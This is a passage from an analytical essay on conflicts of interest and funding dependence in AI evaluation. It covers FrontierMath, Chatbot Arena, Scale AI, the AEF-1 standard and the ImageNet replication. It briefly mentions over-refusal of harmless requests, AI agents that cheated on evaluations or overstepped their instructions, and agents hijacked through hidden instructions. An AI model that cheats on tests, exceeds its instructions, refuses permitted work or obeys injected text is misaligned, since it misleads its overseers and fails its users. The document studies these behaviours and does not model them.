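Some tests are too expensive to build without a large grant. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1–2 million, not including the cost of testing models.

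But a large funder doesn't necessarily choose its grantees' projects. Only about 7% of the money that Coefficient has given Epoch is for a named purpose, such as tracking data centres. Epoch can spend the rest as it chooses, although Coefficient presumably supports Epoch because it likes the questions Epoch studies. Without a record of rejected proposals, nobody can measure how much funders have shaped the choice of topics.

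The evidence on maintenance is weaker. Open Philanthropy expected its grants to last between six months and two years, which is long enough to build a benchmark but not to maintain it for a decade. This fits McGregor's experience. But the benchmark developers who told Li and colleagues that they had stopped updating their work also mentioned a lack of users and incentives, so longer grants might not have been enough.

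Dependence could also affect what evaluators publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for sensitive information. The policy covers access to unreleased models, funding and METR's relationships with AI companies. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company won't share its unreleased model with people who might leak it. But outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator withheld something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassing the company.

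The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes limits on when AI companies can redact the findings of "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work within the companies with much the same access as senior staff. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

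The most worrying possibility is that evaluators soften their findings to keep their access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies share their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after unflattering findings, which suggests that many people in the field take the danger seriously.

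Chan's remark is good evidence that evaluators feel pressure, but Chan gave Axios no example of a softened finding or of a company cutting off a critic. METR does publish unwelcome results, including cases in which AI agents cheated or overstepped their instructions. However, if evaluators were successfully censoring themselves, there would be few public examples.

A shared fund might reduce the pressure that any one company can apply. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a shared fund for assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund.

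An evaluator paid from a shared fund would be less likely to lose its income if it offended one company, though it could still lose access to that company's models. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have put over $10 million into the fund, whose aims include independent evaluations.

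### Bak-Coleman's argument about shared funders

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticised the Forum's letter and the twelve organisations that belong to the Forum. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Outside evaluators are useful for oversight only if they are independent.
2. Evaluators can't establish their independence by asserting it. What matters is whether a reasonable outsider would think them free from undue influence.
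3. Many of the Forum's members get money from charities whose billionaire donors also invest in AI companies.
4. Staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.
5. People would not trust a similar arrangement in the oil, tobacco or drug industries, even if a nonprofit stood between the companies and the evaluators.

Conclusion: the public has good reason to doubt that these evaluators are independent enough to provide oversight.

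The Forum accepts the first premise, since its letter asks companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman takes the second from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which METR considers whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts. METR applies this test to the people who work on an assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to the funding of a whole field. The extension seems fair, because a reader who cares whether an evaluator owns shares in OpenAI may also care who pays the evaluator's salary.

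The third premise is truer of some groups than others, and Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy and Technology as an exception. Shared funders are common in the wider field. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have supported METR and Epoch, and both funders were among the main backers of FAR.AI, a safety research group, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But a list of shared funders doesn't show how much losing one would hurt each group. Coefficient provides nearly all of Epoch's listed donations, while METR doesn't name it among its main supporters.

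Bak-Coleman's main example of the fourth is Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Such careers are hard to avoid in a small field. Kahn writes that few people have both the technical and governance expertise that AI auditing requires, and that AI companies often lure them away with lucrative offers. Excluding everyone who had worked for a developer or a major funder would leave even fewer.

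The analogy with other industries is the weakest part of the argument. A tobacco company benefits when researchers find that smoking is safer than people thought. Many AI safety donors give because they believe AI could be catastrophic, so their influence could just as easily lead evaluators to exaggerate the danger. A donor who also owns AI shares may have mixed interests. Bak-Coleman gives no example of an evaluation that funding distorted in either direction, although an argument about public trust doesn't strictly need one.

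The groups' existing policies answer part of the criticism. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, which removes the most direct financial ties. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. When it publishes an evaluation, it discloses whether the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of any of these companies have funded Transluce. The Forum's letter rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or whose pay depends on their findings.

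These rules mostly concern direct ties to AI companies, whereas Bak-Coleman objects to indirect ones. An evaluator could follow all of them and still get most of its money from a foundation whose donor had invested in Anthropic. The letter requires evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts, but it doesn't specify whether a donor's investments count as a conflict.

Bak-Coleman makes a good case that these evaluators are less independent of one another than their number suggests. If all twelve agreed that a model was safe, or that it was dangerous, this would be weaker evidence than the same verdict from twelve groups with different funders and no shared staff. The case that the evaluators favour AI companies is much less developed.

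## Conflicts of interest

An evaluator whose donor owns part of Anthropic may still judge Anthropic's models accurately. Bak-Coleman's complaint about shared funders therefore needs a reason why such a tie matters before anyone knows whether it has affected a result. Medicine has had one for decades, because doctors often earn money from the treatments they recommend.

### Primary and secondary interests

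The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the standard account in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A professional's primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the patient's health for a doctor or the validity of the results for a researcher. Secondary interests, such as income, promotion or loyalty to friends, are usually legitimate, but they should not outweigh the primary interest. A conflict of interest exists whenever someone's circumstances create a risk that secondary interests will outweigh the primary one. For the curator of a benchmark or an incident database, the primary interest is an accurate record.

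On this definition, a conflict is a fact about someone's situation. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in that company's lawsuit before hearing any evidence, and still has one if the ruling is correct. Pointing out the conflict does not accuse the judge of bias. Someone can also be biased without a conflict, as when a curator with no outside ties overlooks the foreign press.

Thompson focused on circumstances because outsiders can rarely find out why someone reached a judgement, and people are not very good at telling whether money has influenced them. A rule against judging a company whose shares you own is much easier to enforce than a rule against letting those shares sway you.

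A conflict of interest affects how much weight a finding deserves. Suppose an evaluator without a conflict calls 90% of safe models safe, but also 20% of dangerous ones. A second evaluator, who wants to please the developer, calls 95% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones safe. If a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, it is 82% likely to be safe when the first evaluator calls it safe, and 70% likely when the second does. A verdict of "dangerous" is slightly more convincing from the second evaluator (92% likely to be right, compared with 89%), because it goes against that evaluator's interest. These rates are invented, but they show why it is a mistake to ignore everything a conflicted evaluator publishes.

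### Money, jobs, shares, friends and beliefs

Payments are the easiest ties to identify. An evaluator may charge a developer for a test or hope to win the next contract. Evaluators disagree about whether this is acceptable. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. METR works for AI companies without pay.

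When an evaluator refuses payment, the developer has no fee to withhold, but it can still influence the report through the evidence it supplies and the edits it makes. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, under an unpaid agreement. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

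The prospect of a job can be worth more than a fee. A researcher on a nonprofit salary may hope for an offer that includes shares from the company being evaluated. This conflict is hard to police because there may be nothing to disclose until the researcher applies or the company makes an offer.

Owning shares in the company being evaluated gives a person a financial interest in its value, whatever their job. The shares may belong to the evaluator, a spouse or a donor. An AI developer can also own part of the evaluating organisation. If that developer competes with the company, the conflict encourages harshness instead of leniency.

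Friendships can create conflicts of interest as strong as financial ones. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict, and concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. The comparison is useful, but METR's statement covers its staff and AI companies in general, so it does not establish that the people who assessed Anthropic had ties that close to its employees.

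Intellectual commitment is the hardest conflict of interest to deal with. A researcher who has warned for years that AI will deceive people would look foolish if a careful test found no deception, and a researcher who has dismissed the danger has the opposite problem. Some medical ethicists do not count this as a conflict of interest at all. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that everyone has beliefs and that grouping them with payments distracts attention from the payments. They have a point, since an evaluator can return a fee but can't get rid of a belief in the same way. Still, ignoring beliefs altogether would be odd in AI safety, because they are why many people joined the field. It makes more sense to have people with different views check the work than to exclude everyone who has a view.

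### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

The best-documented conflict of interest among AI benchmarks concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. Over 60 mathematicians wrote its problems after signing confidentiality agreements. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, but OpenAI commissioned the main benchmark, paying Epoch for 300 problems that OpenAI owns.

Many of the mathematicians who contributed to Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, its contract allowed it to tell them, but it did not do so systematically. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but had not received permission when the FrontierMath paper came out, so the paper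 did not mention OpenAI.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. The acknowledgment did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

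Those facts emerged in January 2025, after someone complained about the secrecy in a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's score. He said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on them. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians.

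Besiroglu mentioned a separate held-out set of problems that would let Epoch test models independently, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced its result. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on that set. According to Epoch's statement, OpenAI owns and can read the set's 50 problems but does not receive their solutions.

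Epoch then changed its policy, promising to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to make the same information public without being asked. By then, OpenAI had commissioned more problems, including harder ones, so the source of the conflict remained.

### What FrontierMath does and doesn't show

Although OpenAI promised not to train on the problems, it kept another advantage. A company that owns a hard test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, without training any of them on the answers. Other developers could not do this, because Epoch cannot share the questions or answers with them without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch can still test any company's models itself and publish the results.

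Epoch published its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025. The model solved about 10% of the problems, well below the 25.2% in OpenAI's announcement. Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting tools, or a different set of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch's.

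The difference in problems cannot explain the whole gap. Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems and suggested that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. Even if the 290 included all of the earlier problems and o3 failed every one that Epoch had added, a model that solved 25.2% of the 180 would still have solved about 15.6% of the 290. The rest must come from the model, its tools, the computing power or chance.

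A held-out set of 50 problems can detect only a large advantage from access to the answers. If a model truly solves 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A score of 15% would therefore be suspicious, but could still be due to chance. Pooling results from several models would help, but only to a degree, because models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

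There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath or that Epoch made the problems easier for it. Epoch's April result is some evidence against the worst suspicions, because it embarrassed a paying client. But Epoch, a respected curator, agreed to terms that kept OpenAI's role from its contributors and readers. Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI had they known. Readers who saw the 25.2% score in December could not have known that OpenAI, which reported it, owned the test.

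### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that Hugging Face recommended when it retired its own, developed a conflict of interest when the company that runs it began selling evaluations to developers, including those it ranks. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in spring 2025. The company soon raised $100 million, before it began selling evaluations.

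In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The team also estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

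Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models and chance moves each one's score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be about 20 points above the true level on average. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons with the lower-scored model. That is a tiny difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

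Data from the Arena can also help a company train a model to do well on it. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained with a large share of Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test called Arena-Hard, compared with 23.5% when trained without any.

The operators replied that the study contained factual errors. They disputed its figures for open models and pointed out that the 112% improvement came from a test that a language model grades, not from votes on the Arena. They said any provider could test models privately, that they had published this policy in March 2024, and that they listed a score only for the version a company released. They also objected to the study's simulation of private testing, which they said wrongly assumed that all versions were equally good. A company that tests 27 versions and releases the best one may simply be releasing a better model.

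The last objection is partly right, because private testing helps developers find versions that people prefer, and new votes after release should gradually remove the part of a score that was luck. But the published score is misleading at first, and companies that can submit many versions have an advantage. The operators' reply also does not resolve the difference in how much data companies received.

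In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place score on the Arena for Llama 4, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the Arena tested the version people could download, it came 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

Both sides of the dispute had conflicts of interest. The Arena needed popular models from the largest developers to attract visitors, and it was becoming a business that could sell to those developers. Several of the researchers behind the study worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models ranked lower on the same leaderboard. These conflicts don't settle who was right, but readers can give more weight to the count of Meta's 27 versions, which the operators did not really contest, than to either side's view of whether private testing is fair.

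### Scale AI and Meta

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Scale also produces benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge it created with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It runs leaderboards that rank models from Meta and its competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory but kept a seat on Scale's board.

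Meta, Scale's largest shareholder, makes some of the models that Scale ranks, which creates a conflict of interest. Meta's shares carry no votes, so it cannot order Scale to change a score. However, some of Scale's leaderboards use secret questions, which outsiders cannot check for signs of favouritism. OpenAI and Google, two of Scale's customers, reportedly cut back their work with it after Meta's investment. They may have done so to keep their plans for training data from a company half-owned by Meta, which is a more obvious reason than distrust of Scale's benchmarks.

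Scale had a conflict of interest even before Meta bought its stake. It sells training data, so it benefits from tests that reveal gaps in models' knowledge, which developers may pay it to fill. This interest may have done no harm, since curators with no data to sell also like difficult tests, but it could influence which gaps Scale looks for.

No published evidence appears to show that Scale favoured Meta after the deal. One test would be to compare the rankings of Meta's models on Scale's leaderboards with their rankings elsewhere, before and after June 2025. A rise only on Scale's leaderboards could be due to favouritism, but Scale might also have changed its choice of tasks for other reasons. Meta has also released too few models for a small effect to be visible.

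### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to write common rules for situations like these, publishing *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. According to Dave and colleagues, the Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, the research organisation RAND and AVERI, and the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, as Transluce's *Governance* explains. Most of the people who wrote the rules therefore also have to follow them. This is common in professions, but it gives them a reason to avoid rules that would disqualify their own staff.

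Much of AEF-1 concerns the conditions of a particular evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises these as sufficient access, resources, analytic autonomy and openness about methods. At a minimum, evaluators must be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they can examine its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the findings.

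Section 2.2 of the rules bars the company whose system is under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist contains more specific questions about employment and ownership.

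Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules are full of loopholes. The post compares them with long-established policies in medicine, some of which are much shorter. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy is about one. Bak-Coleman also objects that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, so its authors appear to have ignored decades of research on conflicts of interest.

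### Past jobs and future ones

Bak-Coleman's first objection is about employment. The relevant question in AEF-1 is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

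The wording supports this objection, and Bak-Coleman gives examples of its effects. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to OpenAI's report on its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The METR report's AEF-1 checklist omits this person's recent job at OpenAI, although the job would easily fall within the PNAS period. Former employees may be harsher on a company than strangers would be, or may still own its shares, and readers can't consider either possibility if they don't know about the job.

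METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment and disclosed the job talks separately.

Bak-Coleman presents this as an example of the loophole in use, but it also shows that an evaluator can follow the rules without using the loophole. Section 2.4's general requirement covers job discussions because they are plainly a potential conflict, and METR disclosed them. The fault is in the checklist, which lets a less careful organisation answer "No" and disclose nothing more. A question about employment, consulting and job discussions over the past four years would fix most of this.

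Disclosure was less useful here than usual, however, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions, and it described which important evidence was missing. But a reader who worried that the job talks had influenced a judgement could not use that evidence to check whether the judgement was reasonable. Removing the person from the assessment would have protected readers better than telling them about the talks, though METR may have had few people with the same expertise.

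### Competitors, relatives and donors

AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation, but section 2.2 does not mention control by a competitor, so OpenAI could in principle control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shares, but correctly objects that AEF-1 should forbid such control. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a guideline panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

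Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. As Bak-Coleman notes, investing in a company does not mean controlling it. Anthropic may also have sold its shares since. Scale AI is a clearer example of what the gap would allow. If Scale evaluated an OpenAI model under AEF-1, it would have to disclose that Meta owned 49% of Scale, but section 2.2 would not rule out the evaluation even if Meta's shares carried votes.

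Such rules only partly cover family ties. Transluce, which designed its policy to meet AEF-1, bars evaluators if they, their spouses or their dependants have a financial interest in a developer. An evaluator could get around this rule by giving their shares to a sister, to adapt one of Bak-Coleman's hypothetical examples. Extending the rule to every relative and friend would be hard in a small field where many people know each other, but it would not be hard to ask evaluators to report close relationships.

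The last objection is that donors can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Sections 2.2 and 2.4 deal with developers, their competitors and the people who carry out an evaluation, but not with donors who are only investors. For example, Jaan Tallinn, who has backed METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If he still owns the shares, he gains when Anthropic's value rises. One could read the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts as covering this, but an organisation could easily defend a narrower reading.

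Transluce's policy is stricter about donors than these provisions, but it has a similar gap. The revenue percentages it publishes leave out money from outside investors and former employees, so someone who left Anthropic with a large amount of stock could fund Transluce the next day without changing those percentages. A rule that evaluators ask large donors about their holdings in AI developers would cover both cases. Donors might dislike the question, and evaluators who depend on them might be reluctant to ask it.

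Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back, and no checklist could. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives some idea of what this pressure can do. It acknowledges that METR's staff tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it changed any. But many readers would want such comparisons, so the omission limited what they could learn.

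Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or access to models had at most partial independence. AEF-1 assumes that the evaluator already has enough access for a proper assessment. An evaluator with no conflicts of interest could therefore still be unable to choose what to test or to repeat the work the next year.

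### How large sponsorship effects are in medicine

Nobody has measured how much conflicts of interest change AI evaluations. The closest well-studied comparison is research on drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, covers 75 papers that each compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding.

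Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. This is a substantial bias, but sponsors often don't get the result they want. The evidence on side effects was too limited to support a conclusion.

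The bias probably comes from choices that the standard measures of quality miss, including which treatment to compare the sponsor's drug with, at what dose, and which results to publish. On those measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, sponsored studies were about as good as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Heres and colleagues (2006) looked at company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that about 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. Which of two drugs came out ahead therefore often depended on which company had paid for the trial.

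This part of the comparison applies well to AI. A developer that publishes its own scores also chooses the competitors, the tests and the amount of computing power, so it can get a flattering result without falsifying anything. The 25.2% and 10% scores for o3 may both be accurate. Publishing only the best of 27 private versions is like running several trials and reporting one.

The size of the effect in medicine does not carry over to AI safety. Companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, so the 1.27 may partly reflect that choice rather than bias. The direction is also less certain in AI safety, because donors who fear AI may prefer alarming results, and a developer may want its model to look both powerful and safe. The medical evidence therefore applies best to scores that developers publish or pay for, and only weakly to evaluators with charitable funding.

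A bias as large as the one in medicine would be hard to detect in AI evaluations with existing data. To reliably distinguish a 50% rate of favourable results from a 64% rate, researchers would need roughly 200 evaluations with a conflict of interest and 200 without. METR lists 15 evaluation reports. The lack of a proven case of distortion is therefore only weak evidence that no such bias exists.

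## What can correct a curator's choices

Correction is a change to the empirical record that does not depend on the curator's consent. Transparency can make errors and possible biases visible without changing the record. For example, when an evaluator discloses a conflict of interest, readers learn to be careful with a score, but the score stays the same.

The curators of Labeled Faces in the Wild disclosed that some of its names were wrong but did not correct them. Ulrike Grömping tried to correct German Credit by releasing a new version, but this largely failed because researchers kept using the old one. Others therefore have to be able to correct a dataset without its curator, and researchers have to adopt the correction.

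An open revision history sits between the two. For example, a researcher can compare the AI Incident Database's weekly copies to see how many incidents editors later added to last year's total. Such a history reveals unannounced changes and requires little more than storage. It allows correction only if outsiders may publish an amended copy, and they often can't be sure they have permission. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,800 text datasets in which 69% had no specified licence on Hugging Face.

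### Rebuilding ImageNet

Outsiders can also rebuild a test from scratch. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. Researchers had tuned their models against the same public test images for almost ten years, so the scores might have reflected those images more than a general ability to recognise objects.

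The team followed the original procedure as closely as it could. It collected photographs from Flickr, the image-hosting site that ImageNet's creators had used, favoring ones uploaded at about the same time as the originals. It then paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. On the 10,000 new photographs, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The team equated losses of this size with about five years of progress.

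The order of the models barely changed. The model in first place came third, the one in fourth place came first, and AlexNet, a much older model, stayed in 64th. A straight line described the relationship well, with accuracy in percentage points:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was 10 points ahead on the old test was therefore about 11 points ahead on the new one.

With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain a difference of only about one point. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than older ones. They should have lost the most if researchers had merely tuned their models to the old images, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could reproduce the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidates. How strictly someone filters the photographs can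 thus change a score by more than ten points.

The people who rebuild a test also make choices. The team had matched the new photographs to the old ones by the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed the labelled object, and the size of the drop depended partly on this matching. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured these shares again and corrected for a bias in the matching, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

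Another group relabeled ImageNet's existing photographs. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that some models' predictions matched the new labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. Among the more accurate models, scores on the original labels had also become a poorer guide to scores on the new ones, which suggested that the benchmark was nearing the end of its usefulness.

Rebuilding ImageNet largely ruled out the suspicion that a decade of progress was an illusion. But rebuilding takes a lot of labour and good documentation, and even with both, Recht and colleagues found it "astonishingly hard" to match the original. It also can't fix a flawed method for choosing questions. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a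 disadvantage against every other model. A second exam built with the same method and models would have the same fault.

### Whether rankings are enough for safety

In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes from ImageNet that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models, because rankings often carry over from one dataset to another while scores rarely do. The best evidence is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

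If Hardt is right, many of a curator's errors matter less than they seem to. A wrong label or an unusually hard set of questions would change every model's score but leave the better model ahead.

Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language-model benchmarks, for two reasons. One is that nobody outside a company knows what its model trained on, so a worse model may score higher because it had more practice at similar questions. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before the test. This makes sense for mathematics but could defeat the purpose of a safety test, because it would teach all the models to give the answers the test rewards.

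The other reason is that modern benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three, and the overall ranking uses each model's average place. A's places are 1, 1 and 2, averaging 1.33, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, averaging 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third, A's places become 1, 1 and 4, averaging 2. B's places stay the same, so B now leads, although neither model's results have changed.

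Safety tests give little support to the ranking argument. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, changing the prompts and scorer changed the rankings in the middle of the safety table. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from the 48 that gave usable results. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models in similar orders. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often ranked them differently, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero.

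The results for AI agents are even less consistent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared four benchmarks on 12 models and found that their rankings agreed no more than random orderings would (Kendall's W = 0.10, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. But both had the worst possible score on AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

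Neither study shows that the benchmarks are badly made. Refusing a criminal's request and resisting a hijacking may be unrelated skills, and Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations may reflect the nature of safety rather than poor measurement. They also found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a model that refuses often can rank near the top of one benchmark and near the bottom of another. The comparison with ImageNet is a little unfair because Recht and colleagues repeated one procedure, whereas these studies compared benchmarks built by different procedures. A safety benchmark rebuilt from its own instructions might rank models much as the original did.

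Even a perfectly stable ranking would not answer the most important safety question, which is whether a model is safe enough for a company to release. The safest of five models may still be too dangerous. The release decision depends on the score itself, which is the part that replicated badly even for photographs of dogs.

### Rival collections and missing incidents

Researchers can't rebuild an incident database by rerunning the incidents, but anyone can correct its omissions by starting another database that includes cases the first one's editors rejected or overlooked. The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor each include events that the others lack. A competing database costs as much to maintain as any other collection.

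Two rivals can also help estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one database holds 300 incidents, another holds 200, and 120 appear in both. The first database contains 120 of the second one's 200, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of 500. The general formula is

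estimated total = (size of first × size of second) / number shared = (300 × 200) / 120 = 500

Together the databases hold 380 different incidents (300 + 200 − 120), so about 120 more would be missing from both.

This works only if being in one database doesn't change an incident's chance of being in the other. Incident databases break this condition because they rely on the same news sources. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened but journalists covered only 500, and the two databases independently picked up 60% and 40% of those. They would hold 300 and 200 incidents and share 120 (500 × 0.6 × 0.4), as before. The formula would again give a total of 500, missing the 500 incidents that journalists didn't cover.

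Differences in press coverage lower the estimate further, because editors of both databases are more likely to find a story that ran in hundreds of newspapers than one from a single local paper. If this raised the number of shared incidents from 120 to 150, the estimate would fall to 400. The AI Incident Database also uses AIAAIC as one of its main sources, which increases the overlap between those two regardless of how many incidents occurred.

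Other errors would make the estimate too high. If researchers missed 20 of the 120 matches, the estimate would rise to 600, and the databases' different definitions could also make the overlap too small. It's hard to know how far errors in the two directions would cancel out, so it is safer to treat the recorded cases as a minimum, as Mengesha and colleagues do. A credible estimate would need a second list that doesn't come from the news, such as insurance claims or reports that companies must file by law.

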